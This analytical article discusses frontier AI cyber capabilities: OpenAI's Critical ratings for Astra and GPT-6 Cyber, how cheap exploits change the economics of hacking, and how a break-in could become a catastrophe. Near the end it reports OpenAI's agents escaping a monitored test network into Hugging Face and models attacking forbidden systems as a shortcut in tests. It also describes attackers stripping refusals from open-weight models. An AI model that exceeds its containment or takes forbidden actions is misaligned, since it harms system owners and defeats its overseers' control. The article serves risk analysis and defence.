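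On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra and was pausing internal work that did not meet its new security requirements. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached that level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, but the flaws in that test were public and might have been in Astra's training data. OpenAI therefore built a new version with 20 newer flaws, and while working on it, Astra found and used two zero-days. OpenAI also based the rating on Astra's attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system in the expert-supervised tests.

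This is strong evidence of autonomous skill at finding and exploiting flaws. It is weaker evidence about "many" critical systems, because OpenAI describes only a few targets and doesn't say how many would be enough. A single kind of success would satisfy the second condition, and AISI's Zero Energy test, which gave the models only a goal, is close to what that condition describes. But Zero Energy was a simulation without defenders, so it doesn't show whether a model could do the same to a well-guarded company.

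In December 2025, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) described Critical as the level at which models are unsafe to release. Yet OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on September 3, less than four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI reasoned that its new safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. The rating led to a delay and stronger safeguards but did not prevent a wide release. The Next Web commented in August that the framework governs how capable a model may be, not who gets access to it.

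OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, up from High for its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI gave the model to selected Daybreak Red customers first and planned to extend access to all approved customers within weeks. Astra has the same rating but very different access rules.

Critical is the highest rating, so all models that qualify for it are rated the same, even if some are more capable than others. This hardly matters if attackers can soon break into nearly everything, because later models could break into little more. But if skill continues to determine who can break into hardened code, the limitation matters a great deal, because a future model might break into systems that Astra can't and still get the same rating.

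The threshold also depends on how secure the world's software is. If defenders repair every vulnerability Astra can find, Astra may no longer be able to exploit many hardened systems, and it would fall below the threshold without having changed. For the same reason, a model might need much more skill to reach the threshold in 2028 than in 2026. OpenAI could address this by retesting old models on newly hardened software and publishing how many systems each can still break into.

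### Whether cheap exploits make hacking less profitable

In *Another possible cyberequilibrium?*, Jacob Gloudemans argues that AI may reduce the returns to hacking, perhaps so far that looking for flaws in most systems is no longer worth the money. An attacker can often use a zero-day only once or a few times, and the best moment to use it is rarely the day she finds it. If defenders now find and fix the same flaws quickly, most exploits will stop working before that moment comes.

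If good opportunities to use an exploit come at random, once a year on average, and flaws last a random time that averages *L* years, the chance that an opportunity comes before the repair is *L*/(1 + *L*). Ablon and Bogart found in 2017 that flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average, which makes the chance 87%. With an average life of one month, it is about 8%. The expected value of an exploit worth $1 million at the right moment would then fall from about $870,000 to about $77,000.

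Whether hacking still pays depends on whether costs fall even faster. At RAND's estimate of $500,000 for a Chrome exploit, the attacker would now lose money on average. But if AI can produce the exploit for $10,000, she still profits, though less than before.

Gloudemans is most concerned about governments that stockpile exploits for a war. The size of a stockpile is roughly the number of exploits found each year multiplied by the number of years each one lasts. A state that finds three a year and can use each for 6.9 years has about 21. If each lasted only a month, the state would have to find about 250 a year to maintain the same stockpile. That rate would be very demanding for human researchers, but it may not be for AI. In one project, OpenAI's agents wrote exploits for 948 Linux flaws, although those exploits need an account on the machine and many of the flaws were already known.

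The argument is weaker for criminals who can profit from an exploit immediately, for example by locking a company's files. Gloudemans accepts this but considers ransomware and data theft less important, and he expects large businesses to have good automatic tools for finding and repairing flaws within a few years. The argument also depends on fast repairs, so it offers little reassurance to owners of old devices. If code is hardened enough that only the best model can find a flaw in it, that flaw may last until others have a model just as good.

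### Training AI to attack so that defenders can learn

The paper *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* argues that safeguards probably won't keep offensive AI away from criminals. The typical attacker it describes wants to make money from many victims and is limited mainly by a lack of skilled labour. Such an attacker can retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals, or divide an attack into steps that each look harmless. Filtering training data won't help much either, because a model can work out an attack by reasoning about the target, even if it has never seen an example.

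The paper therefore recommends that defenders build attacking agents themselves and use them to predict which flaws criminals will exploit. It proposes training agents to find flaws in real software and developing better tests that cover whole attacks. Developers would confine the attacking agents to closely monitored simulated networks and transfer what those agents learn to other agents that can only defend.

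This proposal makes most sense if greater skill continues to help attackers break into hardened code, because defenders then need to be at least as good as attackers at finding flaws. It is less useful if competent attackers can get in everywhere through old flaws and stolen passwords, since defenders already know about those problems and mostly lack the time or money to fix them.

GPT-6 Cyber partly follows the proposal, because OpenAI trained it to find and exploit flaws for defensive purposes. But OpenAI also lets approved customers use it on their own systems, so it is not confined to simulated networks. A model trained to attack is worth stealing, and OpenAI reports that groups have tried to copy its models by training on their output. A monitored network may also fail to contain the agent, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July. The case for training agents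 to attack therefore depends on containment that AI companies have not yet reliably achieved.

### From breaking in to causing a catastrophe

An attacker who can break into nearly any system will cause a catastrophe only if they want to, can reach enough important systems, and can do damage that people can't quickly undo.

The spread of an existing hacking ability can matter more for catastrophic risk than a further increase in the best model's skill. Most criminals want money, so they need victims who can still pay, and a state that wants to disable an enemy's power grid may fear retaliation. But AI could increase the danger from the few people who want mass destruction, because they would no longer need skilled accomplices. If one person in 10,000 with access to a powerful hacking tool would use it this way, the expected number of such users is 0.1 when 1,000 people have the tool and 100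 when a million do.

How far an attack reaches depends partly on how many important systems share the same weakness. If attackers disable 300 hospitals on the same day through one shared program, many patients may have nowhere to go, whereas other hospitals can usually take the patients if the attacks are spread over a year. AI makes simultaneous attacks easier because an attacker can run many copies of a model at once. Using different software in different hospitals would limit the damage, even if each program were as easy to break into as the shared one.

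An attacker who breaks into an industrial system may still be far from causing lasting physical damage. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) quotes the security company Dragos on a test with a mock power plant. With almost no instructions, an AI model distinguished the industrial equipment from the ordinary computers and found two zero-days in engineering software. These exposed the settings that determine when the plant's circuit breakers cut the power. That information would be valuable to an attacker, but she would still have to change the settings, get past other safety equipment and cause damage that engineers couldn't repair within hours.

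Real attacks in 2026 have been serious but not catastrophic. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget reports that an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, disabled some of its online services for days. The effects would have been much worse if the department had lost its payment records and every backup.

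AI might cause a catastrophe without a human attacker. OpenAI's safeguards for Critical models also have to cover a model that takes harmful actions nobody asked for, including during training inside the company. OpenAI tested for this behavior by giving models very hard tasks in which attacking the surrounding systems was a forbidden shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol tried the shortcut in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. In a similar test without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber left the forbidden systems alone 99.93% of the time.

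If the remaining 0.07% rate held in real use, 10,000 equally tempting tasks would lead to about seven unauthorised attacks. The harm would depend on what the model was trying to do, what it could reach and how quickly someone stopped it. OpenAI can monitor and interrupt models running on its own computers, but nobody can do that for every copy of an open-weight model.
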